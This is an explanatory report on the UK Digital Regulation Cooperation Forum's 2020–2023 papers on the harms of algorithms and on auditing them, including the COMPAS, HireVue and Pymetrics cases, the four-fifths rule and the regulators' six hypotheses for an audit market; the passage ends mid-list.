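# The UK digital regulators' joint work on algorithms and algorithm auditing, 2020 to 2023

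## The four regulators and their paper on the benefits and harms of algorithms

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a voluntary body through which four UK regulators coordinate their work on digital services. In 2021 its members began joint work on algorithms, the automated procedures that rank search results, set prices, screen job applications and flag suspicious payments. On 28 April 2022 they published two discussion papers, one on the benefits and harms of algorithms and the other on auditing, which means checking how an algorithmic system behaves and how the organisation behind it governs it. Further projects followed in 2022 and 2023.

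### Four regulators and a forum without powers

Each member enforces its own body of law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) promotes competition and protects consumers. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) upholds data protection and other information rights. Ofcom regulates broadcasting and communications services, and in November 2020 it gained powers over UK-established video-sharing platforms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial services.

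A single online business decision can fall under several of these regimes. The DRCF's *Annual report 2021 to 2022* (2022) describes one example, Google's August 2019 announcement that it would remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser. These small files let advertisers follow people from site to site. The ICO had an interest because tracking raises data protection concerns, and the CMA because the change could weaken competition in digital advertising.

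The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom announced the DRCF on 1 July 2020. Ofcom's *UK regulators join forces to ensure online services work well* (2020) cited the particular challenges of digital markets and the approaching end of the EU transition arrangements. According to the DRCF's launch document, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, the government was also minded to make Ofcom the regulator of online harms and had asked the CMA to lead a taskforce on digital markets. The FCA was an observer at first and became a full member in April 2021, according to its *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* page. The DRCF's *Plan of work for 2021 to 2022* (2021) had set the date as 1 April.

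No Act of Parliament gives the forum powers or duties. Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the members' chief executives must agree unanimously on decisions, their joint decisions cannot direct or compel any member, and a member can leave by giving notice. Each regulator remains accountable for its own functions. A DRCF paper is therefore not binding, and its ideas gain legal force only if one of the four regulators acts on them under its own powers.

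In December 2021 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the DRCF "a small step", according to UK Parliament's *Digital regulation still not joined-up and effective enough* (2021). The committee found that the forum lacked robust ways to coordinate objectives and settle conflicts between regulators, as Computer Weekly's *UK regulators seek input on algorithmic processing and auditing* reported. The committee recommended expanding the forum and making it a statutory "digital regulation board". A minister recounted this proposal in a July 2022 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022). In 2026 the FCA still described the DRCF as a voluntary forum of four members.

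### The workstream and its definition of algorithmic processing

The March 2021 workplan made algorithmic processing one of four subjects for joint projects, alongside the design of online services, advertising technology and end-to-end encryption. The DRCF wanted to build its members' expertise and spare firms duplicated effort, for example on impact assessments of algorithmic systems. The regulators could draw on their own earlier work, including the CMA's January 2021 paper on how algorithms can reduce competition and harm consumers, the ICO's guidance on explaining AI decisions and Ofcom's research on AI in content moderation. During the first year they held more than 20 events with academics, industry and government.

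The DRCF's *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022) defines algorithmic processing as the processing of data, personal or not, by automated systems. The definition covers machine learning, where a model derives its rules from data, and simpler statistical models. It also covers how an organisation collects and stores the data, and what people do with the results. The regulators defined it this broadly to avoid looking only at machine learning, and cited as a warning the algorithm that the exams regulator Ofqual used for A-level grades in 2020, which relied on conventional statistics.

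### How the regulators produced the paper

A note at the start of the paper describes it as a contribution to debate and says it should not be taken as a sign of any member's current or future policy.

In internal workshops, the regulators first agreed on six priorities: protecting people from harm, upholding their rights, enabling participation in online markets, encouraging trust and innovation, promoting competition, and promoting resilient infrastructure. They then grouped harms and benefits into six areas of focus: transparency, fairness, access, resilience, individual autonomy and competition. They didn't make accountability a separate area because they thought it was fundamental to all six. Finally, they sent a summary and a list of questions to people in academia, civil society, government, industry and consumer groups, and discussed the answers in separate meetings.

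The regulators asked their contacts which area should come first. Transparency, which was relevant to five of the six priorities, ranked first. Fairness and resilience came joint second, although resilience was relevant to only one priority.

The paper draws on published studies, the regulators' own cases and the opinions they gathered. It contains no new measurements and does not estimate how common each harm is, so it is most useful as a list of possible harms and benefits. For example, the regulators acknowledged that nobody clearly understood how widespread personalised pricing was outside insurance and credit.

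### Transparency, access, resilience and autonomy

Transparency here covers how an algorithm works, where an organisation uses it and who is responsible for it. One harm is "invisible processing", the use of people's data without their knowledge. People who do not know about the processing cannot object to it or correct mistakes. The ICO took enforcement action against credit reference agencies that had used customer data to build marketing products. One benefit is that algorithms can generate counterfactual explanations. For example, a lender's system might show a rejected applicant that a higher income or smaller debts would have led to approval.

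UK law gives people a right to know the logic of solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with some exceptions. *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022), a briefing from BCS, the chartered institute for IT, says this right is of little real benefit where even experts cannot follow the algorithm, or where a machine learning model has no explicit logic to disclose. Counterfactual explanations partly avoid this problem, because applicants can learn from them what would change the result without being shown how the model works.

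Access concerns who sees information, products and opportunities. The DRCF cited a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that Facebook showed adverts for science and technology careers to women less often than to men. They suggested this could happen without any intention to discriminate, partly because the system minimised advertising costs and women cost more to advertise to. Algorithms may also widen access, for example by helping lenders assess people with little credit history.

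Algorithms can also both weaken and strengthen resilience. In 2019, according to press reports, fraudsters imitated the voice of an executive at a German energy company and obtained several hundred thousand pounds from its UK subsidiary. The regulators said criminals could also corrupt the data a bank uses to train its fraud detection system, though they named no case. But banks and other firms also use algorithms to detect fraud and block spam.

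The harms to individual autonomy come largely from "choice architecture", the way a website or app arranges the options it offers. For example, some sites display misleading messages about low stock to hurry people into buying. The regulators also quoted a Gambling Commission finding that adverts had encouraged 45% of online gamblers to spend money, but the figure as they gave it covers adverts in general and does not isolate the effect of algorithmic targeting. The benefit they described is control, because people can filter their recommendations or choose when to share personal data.

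### Fairness: the US healthcare algorithm

Developers often try to prevent discrimination by deleting sensitive information such as ethnicity from their data. This can fail because other details may still indicate it, as a postcode may indicate ethnicity. A different problem arises when developers cannot observe what they want to predict and use something measurable instead. The DRCF's main example of this came from the United States.

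Health systems there run programmes of extra help for patients with complex needs and use commercial software to find those patients. Because medical need is hard to measure directly, the software predicted the cost of a patient's care and used the result as a score for referral. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on white patients with the same chronic conditions. Even when the software predicted cost accurately, a Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same score.

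Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving the additional help from 17.7 to 46.5. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this class to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the cause of the disparity because they had unusually rich data on a system in live use. Outside researchers can often document a disparity, but without the algorithm's training data and objective they can only guess at its cause.

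The benefit under fairness is that similar techniques can help to find bias. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, propose drawing a causal model, a map of which factors influence which others. An analyst can then ask whether a visa system would have given an applicant a different answer if their religion had been different. But many causal models can fit the same data, so the analyst also needs experiments and expert knowledge to choose between them.

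### Competition: the poster sellers

Search engines and price comparison sites help customers find more suppliers and help new firms reach customers. But pricing software can help firms avoid competing. The regulators gave the example of a cartel between two small businesses, GB eye and Trod, which both sold posters and frames on Amazon's UK site.

GB eye supplied Trod with posters and also competed with it for retail customers. Trod complained that GB eye was undercutting it. The CMA's *Case 50223* (2016) sets out what happened next:

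- In March 2011 GB eye eased off its price cuts to placate Trod. Its orders on a Monday fell from 416 to 231 within a week.
- By 24 March the two firms had agreed not to undercut each other unless another seller was cheaper. GB eye tried this by hand on about 30 products.
- GB eye sold too many products for its staff to keep up, so in April it turned to repricing software. It set the program to go 25p below other sellers but to match Trod wherever Trod was cheapest.
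- Trod used different software, with GB eye on an "ignore list". When the arrangement faltered that April, Trod threatened to take GB eye off the list and go back to selling its posters at a loss.

The arrangement lasted until at least July 2015. GB eye reported it and received immunity. Trod admitted the breach and accepted a fine of £163,371, according to the CMA's *Amazon Marketplace online sellers fined £160k for price-fixing*.

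The DRCF used the case to show how software can help keep a cartel stable. If a program immediately detects and responds to a price cut, the other side has little to gain from cheating. But people made this agreement, by email and telephone, and they stayed in touch to resolve problems with the software. The regulators also raised a more novel danger, that pricing systems might learn to collude without anyone agreeing to it, but the case is not evidence for this and they gave no example of it.

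### Six takeaways

The regulators drew six conclusions:

1. Algorithms bring many benefits, and responsible innovation can increase them.
2. People cause harm with algorithms both deliberately and by accident.
3. Those who buy or use algorithms often know little about their origins and limitations.
4. When people cannot see that an organisation is using an algorithm, it is harder to hold anyone to account.
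5. A "human in the loop", a person who reviews the system's results, is not a foolproof safeguard.
6. The regulators' own understanding of the risks is limited.

An organisation that buys an algorithmic system may not have seen how it was made. One company may collect the data, another label it and a third train the model. The regulators cited research on AI services sold between businesses, which found that the parties do not always identify who is the "controller" and who the "processor" of personal data, the two roles that carry duties under data protection law. Buyers also cannot be sure that a system will work in their own setting. US hospitals have tried and failed to move their own diagnostic models to other settings. A buyer may be able to have a system retrained for local conditions, but only if it has enough money and bargaining power. Gill Whitehead, then the DRCF's chief executive,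 told Computer Weekly that some firms that plug algorithms into websites and apps "simply don't understand them well enough".

Human review matters because UK data protection law restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and a decision that a person meaningfully reviews is not solely automated. But reviewers may accept whatever the system recommends, which researchers call automation bias. They may also lose concentration or misread the accuracy figures that accompany a facial recognition match. The regulators offered thin evidence for these problems, chiefly one academic article and the ICO's own guidance, and proposed working with specialists in human-computer interaction to learn more. In the meantime, they advised organisations to set up procedures for approving new systems and to keep checking their accuracy once in use.

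The paper suggests steps the regulators could take but does not commit them to any. They could explore public registers of algorithms, run joint schemes for testing products under supervision, or investigate together when a harm falls within more than one regulator's remit.

### What respondents said

The regulators invited comments on both papers and received 31 responses. The DRCF's *Response to Call for Input Submissions* (2022) records general support for the first paper, and agreement that human oversight is fallible and that off-the-shelf systems cause confusion over responsibility. One respondent said human involvement might even increase bias and inaccuracy, for instance in identity checks. The DRCF mostly reported opinion using words such as "several" and "many", so the balance of views is hard to judge.

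Some respondents wanted the paper to cover workers and the environment in more depth. The complaint about workers is better founded, because the paper hardly covers employment beyond biased recruitment and the pay of people who label data. It does have a passage on climate, which includes an estimate that training one large language model emitted about 300,000 kg of carbon dioxide. The Trades Union Congress and the Institute for the Future of Work were among the respondents, but the DRCF did not attribute the criticism to anyone.

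The regulators had written that social media algorithms may polarise people's views by repeatedly showing them emotionally charged material. One respondent disputed that algorithms were an unambiguous cause and pointed to other media, while several others thought the spread of harmful content deserved more attention. In reply, the DRCF cited a 2019 study of YouTube by Ribeiro and colleagues, which it described as giving a more nuanced picture of how recommendations affect the viewing of extreme content.

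Several respondents warned that publishing source code would help malicious users game a platform's systems and spread harmful material further. The regulators had made a similar point in April and suggested giving different audiences different levels of detail. Others doubted that more information would help the public, and preferred short explanations at particular moments in a person's use of a service. The DRCF expected the comments on this paper to be most useful for its next project on transparency, which would look at what buyers of algorithmic systems need to know.

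## The paper on auditing algorithms

The DRCF's second paper of April 2022, *Auditing algorithms*, covers how to check algorithmic systems for harms like those described in the first. It uses "audit" to mean any assessment of such a system, from reading an organisation's policies to inspecting its code.

### The information gap

The regulators' case for audit starts from unequal knowledge. The developers of a system usually know more about it than the organisation that uses it, a point also made in the first paper. That organisation knows more than its customers, and usually more than the regulator that enforces the law against it. Many markets have such gaps, but the regulators thought the complexity of algorithms made them substantially worse.

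An auditor with specialist knowledge can examine an algorithmic system and tell others what they need to know about it. The regulators gave the example of a supermarket that uses facial recognition to estimate the age of customers buying alcohol. Its managers need to know that the system is accurate and does not put them in breach of the Equality Act 2010. Customers who distrust the technology may want an outsider to confirm that it will treat them fairly.

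Lawmakers could also narrow the gap by making organisations disclose more about their systems, or by requiring approval before a system goes on the market. The regulators mentioned both options but did not compare them with auditing.

The regulators interviewed 14 experts from universities, start-ups, civil society and government. They also held a workshop for academics and civil society with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, and another for industry. They chose people with experience of the subject, who could describe the obstacles auditors face, but the group was too small to show how common those obstacles are.

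### What the regulators could inspect

In April 2022 the four regulators had different legal powers:

- The CMA could demand information, including data and code, when it opened a competition investigation, a market study or a merger inquiry. It could also compel people to attend interviews.
- The FCA could require firms to provide information about data and code, visit their premises and compel interviews. It could also make a firm pay for a report by a "skilled person", an approved outside expert.
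- The ICO could carry out checks, on-site tests and interviews, and recover and analyse evidence. Organisations also had to send it an impact assessment before processing personal data if they could not reduce a high risk to the people concerned.
- Ofcom was preparing for the Online Safety Bill, which would let it audit online platforms and obtain skilled person's reports.

Some regulators had already used their powers or other schemes to audit algorithms. The CMA had sent mystery shoppers to price comparison sites, and the ICO was trying out its AI toolkit in "friendly audits". Ofcom spot-checked the comparison sites it accredited for phone, broadband and pay-TV services.

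Parliament has since extended the powers of two of the regulators. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can remotely watch a platform's algorithm work in real time, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online Safety Act* (2025). Ofcom's *Online safety information gathering guidance* also covers notices that require a company to perform a test. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA set rules for firms it finds to have "strategic market status". The CMA published its final decision on Google's mobile platform under this regime in October 2025.

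### Three types of audit

In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether an organisation has the right policies, oversight and documentation for a system and has followed them. The audit can show who is responsible for the system and whether staff question its recommendations or just accept them, but not that the system works well, because an organisation with good paperwork may still have a faulty algorithm.

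In an empirical audit, the auditor measures a system's effects from its inputs and outputs, without looking inside it. In 2021, for example, the Wall Street Journal set up 100 automated accounts to see what TikTok would recommend to them. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority used simulated children to check whether online gambling adverts reached them. Auditors can detect a harmful pattern this way, but generally not its cause.

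In a technical audit, the auditor inspects a system's data, code, training or methods. This can reveal the cause of a problem, but it takes time, expertise and extensive access. The regulators thought a deep technical audit might suit medical screening but would be unnecessary in most contexts. They suggested a regulator could start with an empirical audit and look inside the system if the results were concerning.

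The regulators illustrated all three types of audit with the example of a platform that uses an algorithm to moderate hate speech. Governance auditors would compare the platform's definition of hate speech with the law's. They would also check which posts the algorithm removes automatically, which it sends to staff, and whether staff catch its errors. Empirical auditors would create simulated users, post harmful, harmless and ambiguous material, and record what happened to it. Technical auditors would examine the training data, the goal the developers set for the algorithm, and how they measured its performance.

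Suppose the system wrongly removed harmless posts written in a particular dialect. The governance auditors might miss this if the written policy was sound. The empirical auditors could discover it if they thought to test that dialect, but would not know why it happened. The technical auditors might find that the people who labelled the training data had mistaken the dialect for abuse.

### Google's Privacy Sandbox

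The Privacy Sandbox was a set of tools with which Google planned to replace third-party cookies in Chrome. The CMA feared that Google would stop rival advertising businesses from tracking users while continuing to do so itself, favour its own advertising services and deny users a proper choice over their data. In February 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Google. The DRCF described checks of all three types:

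- For the governance audit, a monitoring trustee would examine Google's internal processes, including how it kept data separate and recorded its design decisions.
- For the empirical audit, other companies would try the tools in Chrome, and Google and the CMA would measure the effects, for example on publishers' revenue.
- For the technical audit, tests would establish whether each tool functioned as intended.

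The technical audit is the least convincing of these examples. The regulators credited it to the CMA, but the tests they described were Google's own, and they did not mention the CMA inspecting the code.

Google never made the change. In July 2024 it announced that it would let Chrome users choose whether to keep third-party cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped that plan too. The CMA (2025) then consulted on releasing Google from its commitments. All fifteen respondents objected, partly because Google might change its mind again. The CMA released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025, and Google announced the same day that it would retire several of the tools.

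By then, the CMA had concluded from the empirical work that publishers would earn materially less if the tools replaced cookies without further changes. But it released the commitments because Google no longer planned to remove cookies, and the CMA's concerns had depended on that removal. The case shows that a regulator can oversee a product while a company is still developing it. It does not show whether the checks would have protected competition after the cookies were removed.

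### The limits of audit

An auditor cannot test every input that a system might receive in use. Testing a machine learning system produces statistical measures such as an error rate, so unforeseen failures remain possible. The auditor may also be unable to reproduce the conditions in which people use the system.

Audit results can go out of date quickly because developers retrain some models weekly or daily to keep up with changes in the world, and the new data may introduce new biases. If a developer retrains a model every week, an annual audit examines about one version in 52. Some models retrain on each user's device, so different users have different versions.

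Feedback between systems also makes auditing difficult. For example, two sellers' pricing programs may each respond to the other's latest price, so an auditor who tests only one program will not see the prices customers would face. The regulators suggested that audit certificates might need an expiry date and should cover only the use the auditor examined. They also recommended risk and impact assessments for harms that are hard to observe in a test.

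### Four problems with existing audits

The people the regulators consulted complained first about weak standards. Outside heavily regulated sectors such as health and aviation, anyone could start selling audits without proving their competence, and some participants feared a "wild west". Many existing standards were general principles that auditors could not easily turn into tests. Without agreed standards, the regulators wrote, an audit could provide advice but not assurance. International bodies were working on standards, but some academics were wary of relying on them because setting standards involves value judgements and civil society often has no say in the process.

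Poor access mainly affected academics and non-profit organisations. Some companies cited trade secrets to refuse them access, and researchers feared legal action if they collected data from websites automatically or created fake users. Facebook threatened legal action in 2020 against New York University researchers who were studying political disinformation, and disabled their accounts the following year. Even auditors with a willing client could struggle, because some clients had built their systems from code found online without recording its source. The regulators did not favour complete openness, partly because details of pricing algorithms can help competitors to coordinate prices. One option they raised was a secure environment in which approved outsiders could analyse an algorithm without compromising privacy.

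People harmed by an algorithm also had few ways to seek redress. An audit might give a rejected job applicant evidence that CV-screening software was biased, but the applicant might not know where to take it. Data protection law lets individuals contest some automated decisions, though critics said it did little for groups. Participants wanted regulators to commit to acting when an audit uncovered a problem.

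Finally, audits were inconsistent. Auditors examined different things and disagreed about what fairness meant, as a dispute over criminal justice software in the United States had shown.

### COMPAS and competing definitions of fairness

COMPAS is a commercial tool for predicting whether people arrested in the United States will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's predictions with what happened over two years and reported racial bias. It stressed that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely to have received a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that there was no harmful bias under the company's own definition of fairness, stressing that a given score was about equally reliable for Black and white defendants.

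Both can be true, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. The software labels 60 people in group A as high risk, of whom 40 reoffend, and 15 in group B, of whom 10 reoffend. In each group, the label is correct for two-thirds of the people who receive it. But among people who do not reoffend, the software labels 20 of 50 in group A as high risk (40%), compared with 5 of 80 in group B (about 6%).

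The regulators noted that many statistical definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive, so an auditor could pass or fail the same software depending on which one they chose. Someone has to decide which definition suits the setting before an auditor can say whether a result is a problem.

### Two audits of hiring software

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants from recorded interviews and online games. In 2020 it hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the work covered one use of the software, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers, and was not a comprehensive audit. The auditors read HireVue's documentation, asked staff and outside groups what could go wrong, and drew up a list of improvements with the company. They relied on HireVue's own account of which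 improvements it had made.

HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they seemed to contain too little for the algorithm to assess. The exercise showed that this rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers. HireVue began scoring those answers by algorithm, and ORCAA reported that this had closed the gap.

HireVue (2021) publicised the conclusion of its auditor, ORCAA, that the company's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* criticises the press release for misrepresenting the audit, and suggests that under clear standards the work might count only as a case study or review. The DRCF also criticised the audit's narrow scope, but imprecisely described it as a review of HireVue's facial analysis technology. HireVue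 had begun to remove facial features from its models before ORCAA started the audit.

Pymetrics, which also screened applicants with online games, allowed a much closer inspection. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how a team from Northeastern University studied the company's source code, internal documents and one client's data in summer 2020. The team wanted to check whether Pymetrics tested every model against the four-fifths rule, a US hiring guideline, before using it. They manipulated the data on a client's existing employees but could not get a biased model past the test. The software did not stop a careless or malicious data scientist from releasing an untested model, but the team was satisfied by a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

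Pymetrics passed the audit, but both sides had agreed beforehand that the auditors would not question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. The auditors also did not examine whether the games predicted performance at work. Four of the paper's eight authors worked at Pymetrics. The company paid for the audit before the auditors delivered their findings, and the auditors kept the final say over what they published.

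Both companies could tell customers that an outside auditor had found their software fair. A customer would need to read the reports to learn that one team had relied on documents and interviews while the other had tested the code.

### What the four-fifths rule leaves open

Under the four-fifths rule, a hiring process has an "adverse impact" on a group if its selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Investigators also check whether the difference is too large to be due to chance. Suppose one vendor screens applicants for two jobs, with these invented results:

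| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 120 of 200 (60%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 0.70 |
| Warehouse worker | 80 of 200 (40%) | 84 of 200 (42%) | 0.95 |
| Both jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 168 of 400 (42%) | 0.84 |

The vendor passes when its results are combined, although its analyst model clearly fails. White applicants do less well in the warehouse job, which lowers their overall rate and hides the gap.

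Testing each job separately would also miss some disparities. In another invented example, 100 people from each of four groups apply for one job, and the software recommends 40 white men, 60 white women, 60 Black men and 40 Black women. Men and women have the same success rate, 50%, and so do Black and white applicants, but Black women succeed only two-thirds as often as Black men. The rule also doesn't test whether the software picks good employees, so an employer who chose at random from a large pool would normally pass.

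Something like the first example happened with Pymetrics. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications that Pymetrics had screened between December 2018 and December 2022. Overall, Pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions. Most applicants had not stated their race, and the researchers expected the true extent of adverse impact to be greater.

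This does not mean the 2020 audit was wrong. Wilson and colleagues checked the tests Pymetrics ran before putting a model into use. Those tests used a reference group of earlier players, while Bommasani and colleagues studied actual applicants. The auditors had warned that the reference group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. Pymetrics said it kept testing models after release, but the audit did not cover those later tests.

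### How much auditing was there?

The DRCF wrote in the paper's summary that algorithmic auditing was "not conducted extensively", but wrote later in the paper that it was "already in extensive use".

The regulators' broad definition of audit could reconcile the two statements. It covers Google's engineers reviewing one another's code, banks checking their financial models and regulators investigating companies, so audit in this sense may well have been common. Independent audits sold by outside firms could still have been rare, and in both passages the regulators described the market for them as immature. But they did not draw this distinction, and both statements are about algorithmic auditing in general.

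The paper cited a count of 62 academic audit studies in English but gave no estimate of how many audits companies or regulators had carried out, so it could not settle how common auditing was. If many organisations already audit their own systems, the priority for regulators is common standards and outside scrutiny, but if few do, regulators first have to give them a reason to start.

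## Six hypotheses about regulators and the audit market

At the end of *Auditing algorithms*, the DRCF set out six hypotheses, numbered H1 to H6, about how regulators could make audits more common and more reliable, and asked for comments. Most concern third-party audits, in which the auditor is neither the regulator nor the organisation that builds or uses the system.

### What the regulators proposed

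The regulators wrote only that "some regulators" might take on each role, and did not say which. Put plainly, with the main benefits and drawbacks they saw, the six ideas were:

| | Possible role | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Explain how an outside audit could help a firm show that it complies with the law | Firms know better what to do, and their demand brings competition among auditors | Firms may have less freedom to try new kinds of audit |
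| H2 | Issue guidance on how outside auditors should work and report | One audit could satisfy several regulators, and new auditors could enter the market more easily | Guidance may be too general, or fall behind new harmful practices |
| H3 | Help standards bodies turn legal requirements into tests | Auditors know what to check | Some requirements cannot or should not become tests |
| H4 | Give auditors and the public a secure way to share information, such as a confidential database | Regulators can spot new harms and open investigations | The information may be poor or unclear |
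| H5 | Accredit auditors, some of whom could certify systems | Regulators need to do fewer audits themselves, and the public may trust algorithms more | Without rules on openness, accreditation could weaken accountability |
| H6 | Expand regulatory sandboxes | Firms find problems before launch | Firms may have to apply to several regulators separately |

Under H1, firms would have a reason to commission an audit. But a good result could only indicate that a firm was more likely to be complying, because under some laws the courts make the final decision on compliance.

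H5 would change the regulators' own work the most. Accreditation is formal approval of an auditor as competent, and an accredited auditor might then certify that a system meets a standard. The regulators described this delegation as weaker regulation than inspecting systems themselves, but auditors could cover far more systems than a regulator's staff. The regulators thought outside audits might work better alongside their own inspections than in place of them.

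The sandboxes in H6 are schemes in which firms test a product with a regulator's supervision and advice. The ICO already ran one, in which it had advised Onfido, a developer of facial recognition technology, on how to measure and reduce bias without breaking data protection law.

### For and against an outside market

Some of the experts the regulators consulted doubted that regulators could ever audit algorithms on the scale needed. Firms could check their own systems more cheaply and flexibly, but the regulators thought this was probably suitable only for lower-risk systems. They also thought it might be slow to catch on, and compared it with sustainability reporting, which 96% of the world's 250 largest companies did by 2020 but which had taken more than 20 years to become common. An outside audit market, with standards agreed between regulators and industry, was a middle option between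 audits by regulators and checks by firms themselves.

One model was Cyber Essentials, a voluntary UK cybersecurity scheme. The National Cyber Security Centre worked with the IASME Consortium to write a standard for small businesses. A business can assess itself or have an approved firm test its systems, and its certificate shows which it chose. The scheme has created a market of firms that offer certification.

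Algorithms would be harder to fit into such a scheme. Cyber Essentials applies one standard to many businesses, but the right test of an algorithm depends on what the algorithm is for. The dispute over COMPAS showed that experts can disagree about what counts as fair even for a single product.

Critics also doubted that auditors would look hard for problems if the companies they audited were paying them. The regulators compared such auditors to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the debt they rated and whose failings contributed to the 2007–2008 financial crash.

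Some experts feared that large technology companies and the "Big Four" accounting firms would dominate the audit market. Without agreed standards, clients might choose an auditor simply because they recognised the name. Skilled auditors were also scarce, and people who left a technology company to become auditors might then check their former employer's systems.

The regulators suggested standards for auditors' independence, and fines or bans for auditors who did not meet them. The people they consulted disagreed about auditors' legal liability. Some said too little protection from liability would discourage auditors, while others said the public would not trust audit firms that bore none.

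None of these measures changes who pays. The regulators did suggest extending the FCA's "skilled person" reports, which give the client less control, to digital companies. The company still pays for the report, but the regulator orders it and specifies what it must cover.

### The call for input

The regulators invited comments on both papers from 28 April to 8 June 2022. The percentages in the DRCF's summary imply that the 31 responses came from five individuals, eight private firms and 18 other organisations. Sixteen respondents commented on only one of the papers. The DRCF did not say which paper each of them addressed, so the number who commented on the auditing paper is unknown.

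Twenty-three organisations agreed to be named. They included Meta, Microsoft, the consumer group Which?, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and Deloitte, one of the Big Four firms that some experts feared would dominate the audit market.

The reactions were as follows:

- **H1 (how audits support compliance):** Respondents generally agreed. One asked why firms would pay for audits at all without regulatory oversight. Several warned that an audit covers one use of a system at one moment and may not change how the organisation behaves.
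- **H2 (guidance for auditors):** Respondents generally agreed, mainly because joint guidance would make audits more consistent. Some worried about the work of writing it and keeping it up to date.
- **H3 (testable standards):** Most wanted regulators to work with existing standards bodies. But several said that firms could cheat the tests, for example by adjusting the data they gave the auditor.
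- **H4 (information sharing):** Many opposed this. They feared data breaches, the loss of trade secrets and damage to relations between regulators and industry.
- **H5 (accreditation):** Respondents were generally positive and thought accreditation would make auditors more trustworthy.
- **H6 (sandboxes):** Respondents were positive, especially about the help for smaller firms. One cautioned that sandboxes would be of limited use unless they were cheap and simple.

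The DRCF did not publish how many respondents supported or opposed each hypothesis. Its opening summary reported that several respondents had warned that accreditation would bring high costs for regulators and disproportionate burdens on audit firms. The detailed section on accreditation (H5) called respondents "generally positive" and did not mention cost. Respondents may well have liked the idea and worried about the cost, but readers who go straight to the H5 section will miss the main objection.

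### One response in full

The Institute for the Future of Work, a research charity, published its own submission. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Response to the Digital Regulation Consultation Forum consultation on algorithmic auditing* (2022) supports all six hypotheses but goes further than the regulators on most of them:

- On H1, the Institute wanted external audits to be compulsory wherever an algorithm might affect people's access to work, or its terms, conditions or quality. It did not think a system should first have to count as high-risk.
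- On H2, it wanted a single set of procedures signed off by all four regulators, with minimum "red lines" in an Act of Parliament.
- On H3, it argued that numerical tests could not capture everything. Auditors who assess the quality of work would also need to talk to the people affected.
- On H4, it wanted information to flow both ways, with regulators telling the public and researchers what they had learned about harms.
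- On H5, it supported accreditation but said that organisations offering only simple bias audits would not be sufficiently qualified.
- On H6, it proposed a sandbox for testing how algorithms affect "good work".

The DRCF left out two of the Institute for the Future of Work's more demanding points, compulsory audits at work and the warning about simple bias audits. It also seems to have misread a third, the Institute's warning that firms might use external audits haphazardly if they did not know when they needed one. The DRCF instead reported that regulators should tell firms about the "haphazard risks" of auditing.

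The comparison also suggests that H4 had little support. The DRCF cited one respondent who called access to information "essential" and one who wanted regulators to share information with the public. The Institute made both points, so these may be the same respondent.

### What the audit firms said

In September 2023, the regulators then turned to the firms that sell audits, and the DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023) announced research into this market. The market mattered to the regulators because some of them expected to use outside auditors in their own work, for example to write skilled person reports or to monitor a company's commitments. The DRCF told firms to look out for chances to take part, but it did not open a consultation. Its articles on the subject in July 2024 and January 2025 did not mention a second call for input.

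By 2024 the DRCF was calling the market "AI assurance", meaning the measurement and communication of evidence about how reliable an AI system is. The DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) gives five findings from interviews with providers:

1. Providers wanted clear, widely accepted standards, and accreditation based on them. Some preferred standards for particular uses to general ones. They warned that standards without enforceable rules could turn assurance into box-ticking.
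2. They had no agreed definition of AI assurance, and the services they sold under that name varied widely.
3. They thought regulators could increase demand. Many said clients came to them mainly to protect their reputation, but foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act were becoming more important. They needed to do more work before they could offer assurance for UK rules such as Ofcom's online safety regime or the CMA's digital markets regime.
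4. They struggled to get access to clients' systems and data, especially when another company had supplied the system. Some dealt with this by placing staff in the client's team or having access written into contracts.
5. They had trouble finding staff with the right mix of skills. Smaller firms lacked people, while larger ones could lack expertise in areas such as facial recognition.

Audit providers gain when regulators create demand for their services, so their views on regulation are not neutral. The DRCF did not say how many providers it had interviewed. Their reported lack of readiness for UK rules is still credible, because it would not help them sell their services. They were unready partly because the CMA's new digital markets powers did not come into force until January 2025.

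Many providers also offered ways to fix the problems they found. This is useful to clients, but it adds to the doubts about independence, because an auditor that has helped repair a system may later have to judge its own work.

The regulators gave a partial answer to H1 in the DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025), which sets out where outside assurance could help firms under each regulator's rules:

- Ofcom recommended that online services consider outside assessments when they assess the risks on their platforms.
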